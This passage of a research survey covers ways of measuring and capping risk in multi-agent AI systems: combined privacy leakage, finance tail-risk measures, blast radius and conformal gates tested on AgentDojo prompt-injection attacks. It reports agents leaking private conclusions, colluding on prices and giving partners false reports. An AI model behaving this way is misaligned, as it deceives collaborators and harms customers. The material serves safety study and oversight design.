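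For this reason, EAIR records six things separately for each run: whether the specified failure was possible, whether anything went wrong along the way, whether the failure occurred, whether it reached the final outcome, whether a later step stopped it, and whether the team completed its task. A retailer that recorded only the final outcome would not know how much its safety depended on one late check.

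Ma and colleagues also had AI agents diagnose the failures and change the workflows' controls. In 20 new runs per risk, the targeted failure did not occur in four of the tests and occurred three times in the discount test. Each repair used one model, and a failure that never occurs in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 14%.

### Facts that are harmless apart

Private information can leak through a combination of disclosures. Suppose the intake agent tells a caller that order 5512 was for a blood-glucose meter, and the payment agent says that order 5512 belongs to Ana Ruiz. Neither fact alone reveals anything about a person's health, but together they suggest that Ruiz has diabetes. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes this combined leakage as the outcome that controls on single steps address least.

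Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, set three exact conditions for a harmful conclusion drawn from combined information: the conclusion must be sensitive, no single piece of information may be enough to support it, and some set of two or more pieces must support it. They wrote 1,000 cases that meet these conditions and tested six models on them. Each case involved one agent with several tools, not a team of agents, and the agent could finish its task without revealing the conclusion.

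The agents completed 98.0% of the tasks but revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two pieces of information to 93.4% when it depended on five. The agents needed all of these pieces for their tasks, so requiring more of them did not make leakage less likely. The researchers built every case to contain the risk, so the figures do not measure how often it arises in ordinary use.

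*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) uses 119 scenarios to test whether an outside agent can work out something private by questioning several defending agents, each of which holds one table of harmless facts. The researchers gave the outside agent a correct plan so that poor planning would not hide a leak. Because a team could protect privacy by uselessly refusing every question, they also tested harmless questions that required combining facts in the same way.

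The table compares defenders that reasoned separately with defenders that shared their records of past questions and answers and voted on each new question. Any one of them could block an answer.

| Model | Private conclusions blocked, separate | Harmless questions answered, separate | Private conclusions blocked, shared | Harmless questions answered, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 68.9% | 86.5% | 70.2% |
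| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 63.6% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

For Qwen and Gemini, the two rates for separate defenders average exactly 50%. A team would get the same average by refusing every question or by answering every question correctly, so these defenders showed no overall ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. Sharing records and voting raised the average to between 77% and 80% for all three models. The shared records may not explain the whole gain, because single Qwen defenders did about as well when they used only their own records and voted several times on each question.

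### Measuring what one more message adds

A single message may look harmless because most of its effect comes from what others have already revealed. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, separate these effects for an agent that reads a company's private documents and searches the web. A classifier estimates the probability, P, that someone who sees only the searches could learn private facts. For each new batch of searches, the researchers calculate

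direct leakage = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)

added leakage = max(0, P(recent searches with the new batch) − max(P(recent searches without it), 0.5)).

If the new batch has a probability of 20% on its own, its direct leakage is zero. If the same batch raises the probability for all recent searches from 45% to 80%, its added leakage is 0.3. A filter that looked at each batch separately would let it through.

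Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, only to do better research raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but the share of runs that leaked rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. When the researchers also penalised the larger of the two leakage figures, the model succeeded in 58.1% of runs and leaked in 6.5%. This suggests that an agent can learn to limit what its searches collectively reveal without becoming much less successful at research.

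Other tests count private data anywhere in the agents' joint record, even if no one has to combine separate pieces to reveal it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) analysed 4,979 traces from five older models. Teams leaked private data in 27.2% of final answers, compared with 43.2% for single agents. But 68.8% of the team traces contained a leak in messages between agents, and 68.9% contained one in the final answer, the messages or the shared memory.

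The 68.9% figure covers data that one agent gave another unnecessarily, which is less serious than giving it to a stranger. A single agent cannot leak this way, so only the final answers allow a fair comparison between single-agent and multi-agent systems. The internal figure is still useful to a retailer that stores its agents' messages, because someone could steal them. More agents also mean more chances to repeat a secret. In *PRISM* (2026), the share of tasks that leaked one rose steadily as pipelines grew from one agent to four.

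### What exact accounting looks like

Differential privacy, a mathematical method, can put a firm limit on combined leakage by adding random noise to published results so that no one person's data affects them much. A release has a privacy loss of ε if adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of every possible result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 when ε = 0.1.

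Suppose ten agents each publish a noisy count of the customers who received a refund for some type of product, at ε = 0.1. Each release changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^0.1. These factors multiply, so the ten releases together change the probabilities by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7. The total privacy loss is therefore at most ε = 1, even if later agents choose their questions after seeing earlier answers. The noise also makes the retailer's figures less accurate. With the usual type of noise, each count would be off by 10 customers on average.

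For many releases, the advanced composition theorem gives a tighter limit. Except with a small probability δ, the total cost of k releases is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With δ set to one in a million, the theorem gives a total ε of at most about 27 for 1,000 releases at ε = 0.1 each, compared with 100 by simple addition. For ten releases, simple addition is better because it gives 1, while the theorem gives about 1.8. An ε of 27 is far too high to promise much privacy, but the retailer can calculate the total in advance and stop publishing long before reaching it.

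### Why agents' messages have no such guarantee

Differential privacy works because its designers know exactly how the noise behaves. Nobody can calculate how much one customer's record changes the probability of every message a language model might write. An agent that can see the record might copy it word for word. It would almost never write the same text without seeing the record, and a small ε doesn't allow such a large difference in probability.

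Leak rates from tests cannot fill this gap, because they do not add up in the same way. In Qiao and colleagues' cases, every piece of information is harmless on its own by definition, so adding up the separate leaks would give zero. The rates also depend on how well the reader draws conclusions. When Gurung and colleagues replaced their usual AI judge with Claude Opus 4.7, the measured leakage from their privacy-trained model rose from 7.3% to 14.3% on the same 100 tasks, and a better reader might find still more.

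*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) measures leaks using mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another on average. Suppose each agent in a pipeline has its own secret, and its output reveals at most ε about that secret. (This ε is an amount of information, not the ε of differential privacy.) The paper's theorem limits what the output of N agents reveals about all the secrets to (2ᴺ − 1)ε, which is 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five.

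This limit may be much higher than necessary. If each agent's public inputs are unrelated to the other agents' secrets and messages, the limit is the sum, or 5ε for five agents, because processing a message cannot add information about the secrets used to produce it. If the inputs are related, neither limit is reliable. A message that reveals nothing on its own may reveal a great deal when combined with another document, as with the two facts about order 5512.

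In one of Asif and Amiri's tests, the average measured leakage roughly doubled, from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, while their limit rose tenfold. Special training cut measured leakage by 75% to 90% in most tests. But their method gives a lower bound on the true leakage, so it can show that information leaked but can't rule out that more did.

A retailer that needs a privacy guarantee can let its agents see only differentially private counts, not customer records. Anything the agents write from those counts has the same guarantee, because further processing cannot weaken it. This would suit an agent that reports refund trends but not one that has to refund a named customer.

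### Tools that audit whole teams

Several tools now measure risk across a whole team of agents. *From Tasks to Teams* presents M-SAEA, an auditing agent for teams that handle financial tasks. It runs ten probes across four layers (the model, the workflow, the interaction between agents and the whole system) and returns risk scores from 0 to 100 with a written explanation. In tests with six models, it exposed problems such as outdated information and agents interfering with each other's timing. The abstract reports few false alarms but gives no rate.

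*RISKLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that scores task success and risk separately on the same trace, so a team can complete its task and still receive a high risk score. The toolkit has detectors for four risks: sellers keeping prices high together, agents misreporting what they know, negotiators failing to agree, and teams reacting too slowly to bad news. In one demonstration, an agent with private information gave its partner false reports between 37.5% and 75% of the time in eight experiments.

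EAIR also includes an auditing agent. It found all 44 planted failures in a set of 100 traces. Of its 81 findings, 80 cited steps that were in the trace, which confirms that the steps happened but not that they caused harm. The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 traces with no planted failure. Some of those may have been genuine, since it was free to report any problem, but a person would have to check them.

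### What a single score hides

RiskLab's score for price collusion shows what can be lost when a tool merges several signals. The score is

0.4 × price level + 0.3 × price trend + 0.3 × share of rounds with a high price.

The price level is the average margin over cost divided by 50, and the trend is the average rise per round divided by 2. Both have a maximum of 1. Suppose any price of $15 or more counts as high. Sellers with a cost of $10 who charge $15 for ten rounds score 0.34, and so do sellers with the same cost who charge $10 for five rounds and then $17 for five. Customers overpay by an average of $5 in the first market and $3.50 in the second, but only the second shows a sudden jump that a regulator might want to investigate.

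Combining different risks into one score also makes the ranking of models depend on how much weight each risk gets. In the EAIR tests, DeepSeek V3.2 sent the wrong discount status to customers in 60% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 7%. DeepSeek chose the wrong contract reviewer in 37.5% of runs and Grok in 79%. With equal weights, Grok has the lower combined risk, at 43% compared with 49%. If choosing the wrong reviewer counts twice as much, DeepSeek has the lower combined risk, at 45% compared with 55%. Across all five EAIR tests, no model was the safest on every risk, so any overall ranking would depend on the weights.

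The choice of average also matters. Qiao and colleagues combine task completion and privacy protection using a harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low. Their agents completed 98.0% of tasks and protected privacy in 11.4%, which gives a score of about 20. An ordinary average would give about 55 and make them look mediocre rather than unsafe.

A single score can still help a retailer decide which of many workflows to inspect first, but it is a poor test of a limit whose breach cannot be offset by good results elsewhere. If a team exceeds the spending cap for every customer but has no other failures in a five-part audit, its average failure rate is only 20%. The retailer would do better to treat the cap as a separate pass-or-fail check.

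## How can the size of a loss be counted as well as its chance?

A pass-or-fail check gives the same result whether a team exceeds a spending cap by $5 or $5,000. Expected loss, the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, distinguishes the two, but it can be the same for a likely small loss and an unlikely catastrophic one. Suppose agent A has a 10% chance of losing $1,000 on each batch of refund claims, and agent B has a 0.01% chance of losing $1,000,000. Both have an expected loss of $100 per batch, although only agent B could bankrupt a small retailer.

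### Measuring the worst cases

Banks use two other measures for this purpose. Value at risk (VaR) at 95% is the smallest amount that losses stay at or below in at least 95% of cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 95%, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

| Measure | Agent A: 10% chance of losing $1,000 | Agent B: 0.01% chance of losing $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
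| Expected loss | $100 | $100 |
| VaR at 95% | $1,000 | $0 |
| CVaR at 95% | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Agent A loses $1,000 in every one of its worst 5% of cases. Agent B loses $1,000,000 in one in 500 of its worst 5% of cases and nothing in the rest, so its average loss across them is $2,000. Agent B looks harmless under VaR at the 95% level because its loss is too rare to count. CVaR at that level is the $2,000 average, which still understates how large the loss would be, since agent B loses either $1,000,000 or nothing. At the 99.99% level, its CVaR is the full $1,000,000, so a retailer should check more than one level.

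A common shortcut calculates CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. That works when losses vary smoothly, but agents often lose nothing. Agent B's VaR is zero, so the shortcut averages the losses from every batch and gives $100 instead of $2,000.

Rare losses are also hard to measure. A tester who ran agent B on 5,000 batches would have a 61% chance of seeing no loss. In *CoVaR*, a study of risk in the banking system, Adrian and Brunnermeier consider the advantages of CVaR over VaR mostly theoretical, because there are too few extreme losses to estimate their distribution accurately. A retailer may at least know the largest payment its agent can make, even if the agent has never made it.

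### Why separate checks can miss the team's risk

Suppose two agents each have a 4% chance of losing $100, so each has a VaR of zero at 95%. If their losses are independent, the chance that at least one loses money is 7.84%, so the pair's VaR is $100. A retailer that checked each agent separately would find no risk at this level.

| Measure | One agent | Pair, independent losses | Pair, losses only together |
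|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $4 | $8 | $8 |
| VaR at 95% | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| CVaR at 95% | $80 | $103 | $160 |

VaR also ranks the two pairs in the wrong order for a retailer worried about large losses. The pair that fails together loses $200 in 4% of cases, but its VaR is zero because 4% is less than 5%. CVaR correctly ranks this pair as more dangerous. The CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs, however the losses are related, so a retailer can limit a team's CVaR by limiting each agent's.

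### Choosing the safest chain of agents

In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) use VaR to choose which agents should carry out a job. They draw the options as an agent graph with no loops, in which each point is a stage of the job and each arrow is an agent that moves the job from one stage to another. A path from start to finish is a chain of agents that can complete the job.

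Each agent's run receives a loss score, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle. A chain's loss is the largest loss of any agent in it, and the aim is to find the chain whose loss has the lowest VaR. Testing every chain soon becomes impractical, since 20 successive choices between two options produce more than a million chains.

Their algorithm, BucketedVaR, avoids this by dividing a risk budget among the agents. Here the budget is the share of runs in which the loss may exceed the reported limit, which is 5% for VaR at 95%. If the intake agent loses more than $50 on 1% of claims and the payment agent does so on 4%, at least one of them exceeds $50 on no more than 5% of claims. The algorithm has five steps:

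1. **Divide the budget** into equal portions, such as 100 portions of 0.05%.
2. **Move through the graph** from the start, one stage at a time.
3. **Test each agent that leads to the stage.** Run it many times on the outputs of the best chain so far. For each possible share of the budget, find the loss that the agent exceeds only that often.
4. **Keep the best chain.** Take the larger of the new agent's loss and the earlier chain's loss. For each total budget, store the chain with the lowest result, along with its outputs.
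5. **Read off the answer** at the final stage, using the full budget.

Dividing the budget unevenly can give a much better estimate. Suppose the payment agent loses more than $50 on 4% of claims and more than $80 on 2.5%. If a 5% budget is split evenly between the payment and intake agents, the payment agent gets 2.5% and its limit is $80. If the payment agent gets 4% and the intake agent 1%, the limit for the chain falls to $50.

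Shabadi and Alur tested BucketedVaR in four simulations: moving a point through rooms, flying a drone, controlling a robot arm and carrying boxes. The agents had learned by trial and error, and none was a language model. In all four simulations, BucketedVaR found the same best chain as an exhaustive search. In the box test, where the loss was the time spent carrying a box, its estimate of the 95% VaR was 210 steps, compared with 208 for the exhaustive search. Its largest error in percentile terms was on the rooms test, where a limit meant to hold in 80% of new runs held in 82.7%.

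The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the rooms test, with 10,000 samples and 100 portions, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that a loss reported as the 90th percentile is at or above the 51st percentile. Reducing the possible error from 39 percentage points to one would take about 15 million samples.

The estimate is also less accurate when agents' losses are related. If two agents always had identical losses, an even split of a 5% budget would give the 97.5th percentile instead of the 95th. The higher figure is cautious, but it could lead the algorithm to reject the safer chain. In a separate simulation, the estimates stayed reasonable up to a stated correlation of 0.5, but under the formula used, the actual correlation between two agents' losses was the square of that number, or 0.25. Kohli's language-model judges had a higher average error correlation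 of 0.391.

Using the largest loss makes sense for a collision, but not for money. If three refund agents each lose $50, the retailer loses $150, but the largest loss is only $50. A retailer could instead add the agents' limits together. For the intake and payment agents above, the total loss would then be at most $100 on at least 95% of claims.

### Does focusing on the worst cases stop more attacks?

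In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether measuring the worst cases protects agents better than measuring the average. Their system samples possible results of an agent's next action and assigns each a loss. It rejects the action if a weighted average of the largest losses exceeds what remains of a fixed allowance for the run.

| Average over four models | No defence | Ordinary average | Worst-case average |
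|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the user's request that succeeded | 77% | 79% | 45% |
| Attacks in material the agent read that succeeded | 49% | 47% | 30% |
| Performance without an attack | 62% | 59% | 64% |

With an ordinary average, the system gave almost no protection. This may be partly because an ordinary average is lower than an average of the worst cases, so it allows more actions under the same limit. But a looser check would not explain why performance without an attack also fell. Rules and a language model scored losses in points, so the test shows that fewer attacks succeeded but doesn't measure how much money the system would save.

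### What makes a loss severe?

*AURA-Eval* (2026) separates several aspects of severity, including how harmful the action is in itself, how many people or systems it directly affects, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can stop the action in time, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Deleting one file directly affects only one thing, but it is severe if 20 services need that file and nobody has a copy.

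Several of these aspects concern an action's blast radius, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as everything a mistake or break-in can affect before someone must give new authorisation. The blast radius depends on the agent's passwords, file permissions, network access and tools. Telling the agent not to touch the customer database doesn't reduce it if the agent still has the password.

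*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) calculates the blast radius of actions taken by agents that repair computer services. It multiplies each service's share of traffic by the chance that the action will disrupt that service, then adds up the results. Suppose restarting a database has a 10% chance of disrupting a website that receives 80% of traffic and a 50% chance of disrupting a refund service that receives the other 20%. The blast radius is (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.18.

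Traffic is an imperfect measure of harm, since a refund service with little traffic may handle more money than a busy website. The system also labels actions low, medium or high risk by comparing them with 50 past incidents. A "low" label therefore means low relative to those incidents, which may all have been serious.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that the blast radius cannot grow as work is delegated from one agent to the next if each agent can pass on only permissions it already has and every action counts against a shared limit. The proof holds only if software enforces both rules.

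### A formula from bank lending

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would fail to recover, and the amount the borrower would owe. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, proposed a similar formula for agents:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve, who were not writing on its behalf, calculate the probability of harmful action over T steps as 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is a constant hazard per step. They define severity as the size of the harm multiplied by its irreversible share. The reversible share is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected.

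Suppose a refund agent takes 20 steps with a hazard of 0.1% each, so its chance of a harmful action is 1.98%. Such an action costs $50 per customer account. Staff detect 80% of the damage in time and repair 75% of what they detect, so they recover 60% of the cost, leaving a loss of $20 per account. If the agent can reach 500 accounts, the expected harm is 0.0198 × $20 × 500, or about $198.

Nagaraj and Lee also count a share of the permissions an agent doesn't normally use in its blast radius. Banks face the same issue with credit lines, because a borrower in trouble may draw on money that was previously untouched. If the refund agent has an unused permission covering 9,500 more accounts, and the retailer counts 10% of them, the blast radius rises to 1,450 accounts and the expected harm to about $575. Removing the unused permission would avoid the extra $377 of expected harm without affecting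 normal work.

Some harm cannot be reversed, such as a payment that the bank cannot recall. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against such harm, and use CVaR to show why. If an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 has a 0.59% chance, CVaR at 99% is at least $29,500, and repairing other damage cannot lower that minimum. VaR at 99% would not reflect the loss. Their proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop the irreversible action, which is false if a person must approve each payment before it leaves. They acknowledge that the result is weaker if review sometimes works.

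### Does doubling the steps more than double the risk?

Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps less than doubles the probability of harm, although they write that the increase is more than proportional when the hazard is small. If the chance of harm over T steps is p, the chance over 2T steps is 2p − p², which is always less than 2p. With a hazard of 0.1% per step, the chance is 1.98% after 20 steps and 3.92% after 40, just under double. With a hazard of 5%, it rises from 64% to 87%.

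Doubling the number of steps can more than double the risk only if the hazard rises during a run. The formula treats a run with five harmful actions the same as a run with one. If an agent continues after causing harm and the losses add up, the retailer should instead use the expected number of harmful actions, hT, which exactly doubles when the number of steps doubles. At a hazard of 5% per step, the expected number in a 40-step run is two.

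### When the factors move together

Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer if the same event changes several of them. An attack on the refund agent may make harmful actions more likely, hide them from staff and give the agent access to more accounts. The table shows how this might affect expected harm.

| | Normal episodes (97%) | Attacks (3%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harmful action | 1% | 50% | 2.47% |
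| Unrecovered loss per account | $20 | $60 | $21.20 |
| Accounts reached | 100 | 250 | 104.5 |
| Expected harm per episode | $20 | $7,500 | $244 |

Multiplying the first three averages gives $55, less than a quarter of the true $244. Measuring the loss per account and the number of accounts only in episodes with a harmful action raises the estimate to $209, which is still too low because attacks increase both quantities. Calculating the expected harm separately for normal episodes and attacks, then averaging, gives the correct answer.

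Nagaraj and Lee found the same problem in a simulation with invented values, where 3% of episodes involved an attack. Multiplying averages gave an expected loss of $838, when the true figure was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. The size of the error depends on the values they chose, and they say estimating realistic values is an unsolved problem.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose half of all claims are for $10, with a 2% chance of a wrong payment, and half are for $1,000, with a 0.1% chance because the agent checks them more carefully. The true expected loss is 60 cents per claim. Multiplying the average error rate by the average claim gives $5.30, almost nine times as much.

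A similar problem arises when agents share a model. Suppose a fault in the model costs every agent $1,000 on 1% of days, and each agent's other losses are independent and average $5 a day. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, as the number of agents grows, the CVaR of the average loss per agent approaches a minimum. In this example, the minimum is $205 at the 95% level, compared with $5 without the shared fault.

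### What measures from finance could add

Financial regulators face a similar problem, since a bank that looks safe alone may endanger others. Adrian and Brunnermeier's CoVaR is the value at risk (VaR) of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in a given state. ΔCoVaR is the change in CoVaR when that bank goes from its typical state to distress, and it measures how much worse the system's outlook is when the bank is in trouble.

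Suppose the intake agent and the checker each have a VaR of $200 a day. When the intake agent's losses rise from their typical level to $200, the whole team's VaR rises from $400 to $2,600, but when the checker's losses rise from their typical level to $200, it rises only to $500. The ΔCoVaR is therefore $2,200 for the intake agent and $100 for the checker, although their separate VaRs are equal.

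This does not prove that the intake agent causes the other losses, because a forged receipt might mislead all three agents at once. Adrian and Brunnermeier stress that ΔCoVaR measures how losses move together, whether the cause is one institution affecting others or a shared exposure. The measure could help a retailer decide where to look first, but finding the cause would require an experiment.

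The measure also needs a lot of data. Adrian and Brunnermeier used weekly share returns of US financial companies from 1971 to 2013. Agents have no share price that falls when investors expect trouble, so a retailer must wait for recorded losses and may never notice some of them. In 1,000 days of records, an agent's worst 5% would be only 50 days, and the team's VaR on those days would depend on the worst two or three. Statistical models can also use the other days, but only if the relationship between the agents stays stable, and a new model version might change that relationship.

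Clearing networks start from who owes money to whom. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) shows how to calculate what every company can pay when each depends on payments from others. It also proves that a consistent set of payments always exists and is usually unique. Suppose company A owes company B $100, and B owes company C $80. A has only $60, and B has $10 of its own. A pays $60, so B can pay C only $70. A's $40 shortfall costs C only $10 because B absorbs the first $30.

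An agent system might behave similarly if a checker corrected small errors but let large ones through. REPA cannot represent such a threshold because it assumes that each agent passes on a fixed share of an error. But errors spread differently from money, because an intake agent can send the same wrong figure to ten other agents, while Company A cannot pay the same dollar to two creditors.

A clearing model also needs data on how much each company owes, how it divides payments among creditors, and how much money comes from outside, according to *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), a later paper with the same main title. Companies whose agents trade with one another may have these figures in contracts and accounts. Agents that only exchange messages owe each other nothing, and nobody has a standard measure of how much error each one can absorb. Glasserman and Young (2015) report in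 *Contagion in Financial Networks* that even in banking, regulators with access to confidential information lack details about many parts of the system.

Losses can also spread between institutions that owe each other nothing. Glasserman and Young describe how, in August 2007, some hedge funds sold shares to raise cash, and other funds' trading algorithms responded by selling too. A map of debts would not have shown this connection. Similarly, a record of messages between refund agents would not show that they all relied on the same faulty price list.

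## Can accumulated harm be capped or foreseen while agents are running?

A risk budget is a limit, set in advance, on the expected harm from an episode or deployment. For example, the retailer might allow a harmful action in at most 5% of refund episodes. The attempt limit based on competing hazards can enforce such a budget, but it requires an accurate estimate of a rare hazard. Another option is a gate, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and stops the run if the action looks too risky. The retailer then has to choose how strict the gate should be and how to count harm.

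### Harm per step or per episode

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps in each episode, and in one episode out of five, one of those steps sends money to a fraudster. Then 20% of episodes are harmful but only 0.2% of steps are, so a cap of 1% on harmful steps would allow every one of these payments. Extra harmless steps, such as repeated database lookups, would lower the percentage of harmful steps further without preventing any harm.

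Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove in *G-CARB* that for any step budget, if episodes are long enough, every run can stay within the budget even though a much larger share of episodes are harmful.

Averaging over the parts of an action can hide harm in the same way. A payment has several fields, such as the amount, the reference and the recipient, and an attacker may need to change only one. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes a test with GPT-4o-mini in which a gate had a 10% budget for rule violations across all fields. Only 2.9% of fields broke the rules, but the gate let through every field that the attackers had targeted. When each type of field had its own budget, the gate let through none of them.

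A budget per episode avoids dilution within a run, but a 1% budget still allows an average of 50 harmful episodes in a week of 5,000 claims.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting a rule's strictness so that its average loss stays within a budget. It doesn't need a model of how the agent behaves, only a sample of past cases. The general theorem comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). For a gate on refund episodes, the method has four steps:

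1. **Log episodes without a gate.** Record every action and any harm in n episodes.
2. **Score each action.** Give every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1. A gate with threshold λ stops the run before the first action that scores above λ.
3. **Try each threshold on the log.** Count the episodes in which harm would have occurred before the gate stopped the run.
4. **Choose the highest threshold** at which (1 + harmful episodes) / (n + 1) is within the budget.

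Suppose the retailer has 99 logged episodes and a budget of 5%.

| Threshold | Harmful episodes out of 99 | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 13% |

The retailer should choose 0.5. The extra 1 in the formula covers the worst case, in which the next episode is harmful.

To see why this works, suppose the retailer already knew the next episode's outcome at every threshold. It could then choose the highest threshold at which no more than five of the 100 episodes were harmful. If the 100 episodes are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the next episode is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being harmful at that threshold is at most 5% on average. Under the real rule, the retailer assumes the worst about the next episode, so it never picks a higher threshold than this, and a lower threshold can't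 allow more harm.

The correction also sets a minimum budget. With n logged episodes, the corrected rate is 1/(n + 1) even if none of them is harmful, so a budget of 1% needs at least 99 episodes and a budget of 0.1% needs at least 999.

### CARB's ledger of harm

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues apply this method to agents in CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget). CARB keeps a ledger of harmful events that the designers define beforehand. The ledger covers every action the agent carried out before the gate stopped it. In the main test, an episode has a loss of 1 if the ledger contains any harmful event and 0 otherwise.

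The theorem requires that letting a run continue never lowers its loss. An event therefore stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage, for example by recovering a wrong payment. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that guarantees can extend to losses that sometimes fall, provided the method for choosing the threshold is stable. Stable roughly means that one extra episode hardly changes the result.

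CARB tests each threshold by replaying the log. It follows an episode until the gate would have rejected an action, then checks the ledger up to that point. This matches a live run only if the gate does nothing until it stops the agent. If the gate first issued a warning or prompted a retry, the agent might act in ways the log doesn't record.

### Choosing what the gate sees

An action's risk often depends on what happened earlier. Suppose the intake agent copies a customer's bank details into a note, and another agent later uploads the note to a courier's website. A gate with no record of where the note came from would classify the upload as harmless.

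G-CARB, an extension of CARB, links records that share identifiers or copied text. If private data could have reached the proposed action, the scorer receives only the records along that route. Otherwise, it receives the action and the earlier records linked to it. The scorer adds up fixed weights for features such as sending data outside the company and doesn't use a language model. With the published weights, two uploads would score as follows.

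| Upload | Records the scorer sees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Note with copied bank details | Linked records | 0.99 |
| Public returns policy, after an unrelated look at bank details | All earlier records | 0.63 |
| The same returns policy | Linked records | 0.37 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a gate that saw the whole history would stop the harmless upload, while G-CARB would allow it.

The guarantee holds even when the evidence is poor, but the gate then stops more harmless work. Suppose 20% of episodes end in a harmful upload, the rest end in a harmless one, and the gate cannot tell them apart. To reduce harmful uploads to 5% of episodes, it must block three-quarters of all uploads, including the harmless ones.

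### The AgentDojo test

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary office tasks while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The researchers logged 984 episodes for each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. They randomly split each model's episodes 200 times, each time using 492 to set the threshold and the other 492 to test it. For comparison, they used conformal risk control to limit the rate of harmful steps.

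| Model | Budget | Harmful-step rate with step control | Harmful episodes with step control | Harmful episodes with no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

In three of the four settings, step control met its budget but left as many harmful episodes as having no gate. Calibrating on the ledger kept the average share of harmful episodes within budget in every setting. With a 5% budget, G-CARB's average was 3.5% for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3. The step-control gate received only the proposed action, so its worse results may be partly due to having less information.

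This safety sharply reduced task completion. At the 5% budget, G-CARB stopped about 52% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 99% of Qwen3's. Qwen2.5 completed 44% of its tasks without a gate and 17% with a gate that had access to a random selection of earlier records. Qwen3 completed almost none with that gate.

Random selection did about as well as G-CARB when both used the same number of records. This scorer raises its estimate whenever its input includes private data or an attacker's instructions, so removing records at random also prevents some unnecessary stops. The dependency graph helped in an artificial test with 80 leaks and 240 harmless episodes. Every gate stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, while the gate with the full history stopped a third of them and the gate with random records stopped two-thirds.

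### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples and future episodes. A particular batch of claims can still exceed the budget, and the rate can differ between types of claim. For example, the gate could meet a 5% budget overall while 30% of disputed refunds went wrong, if disputed refunds were rare.

Future episodes must also resemble the logged ones. A new model version, a new tool or a fraudster who has learned how the gate works could make them differ. The steps within an episode, however, can depend on one another in any way, because the method compares whole episodes. Lin, Lan and colleagues note that applying a related method, conformal prediction, separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run.

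G-CARB's ledger limits only the harms that its designers listed and that the software can recognise. It looks for exact copies of marked private data, so it might miss a secret that an agent paraphrased. Nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors. The AgentDojo tests used one agent at a time, so they do not show how well the method works for a team of agents.

*CASEL* (2026) keeps a running total of expected harm instead. Before each action, it adds the action's estimated harm to the total and blocks direct execution if the sum would exceed the budget. With a budget of $10 and three actions estimated at $4 each, it would block the third. This limits expected harm only if no estimate is too low. Being right on average is not enough, so the paper calls the method conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee.

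### Accepting or rejecting whole runs

In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) calibrate a rule that accepts a run or hands it to a person. They combine all the steps' risk scores using noisy-OR, so a run whose three steps score 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05 scores about 0.16. The guarantee holds even if the steps are not independent, because the method sets its threshold by checking which logged runs failed. A misleading score would only make the rule hand more good runs to a person.

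They tested the method on an agent that searched Wikipedia passages and sometimes used a counting tool. The target was to keep accepted but faulty results to at most 8% of tasks. Partway through, they made the tasks so much harder that the search failed 91% of the time.

| Method | Accepted and faulty | Handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the final answer | 35.5% | 56.4% |
| Checks the whole run, fixed calibration | 22.9% | Not stated |
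| Full ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% | 86.4% |

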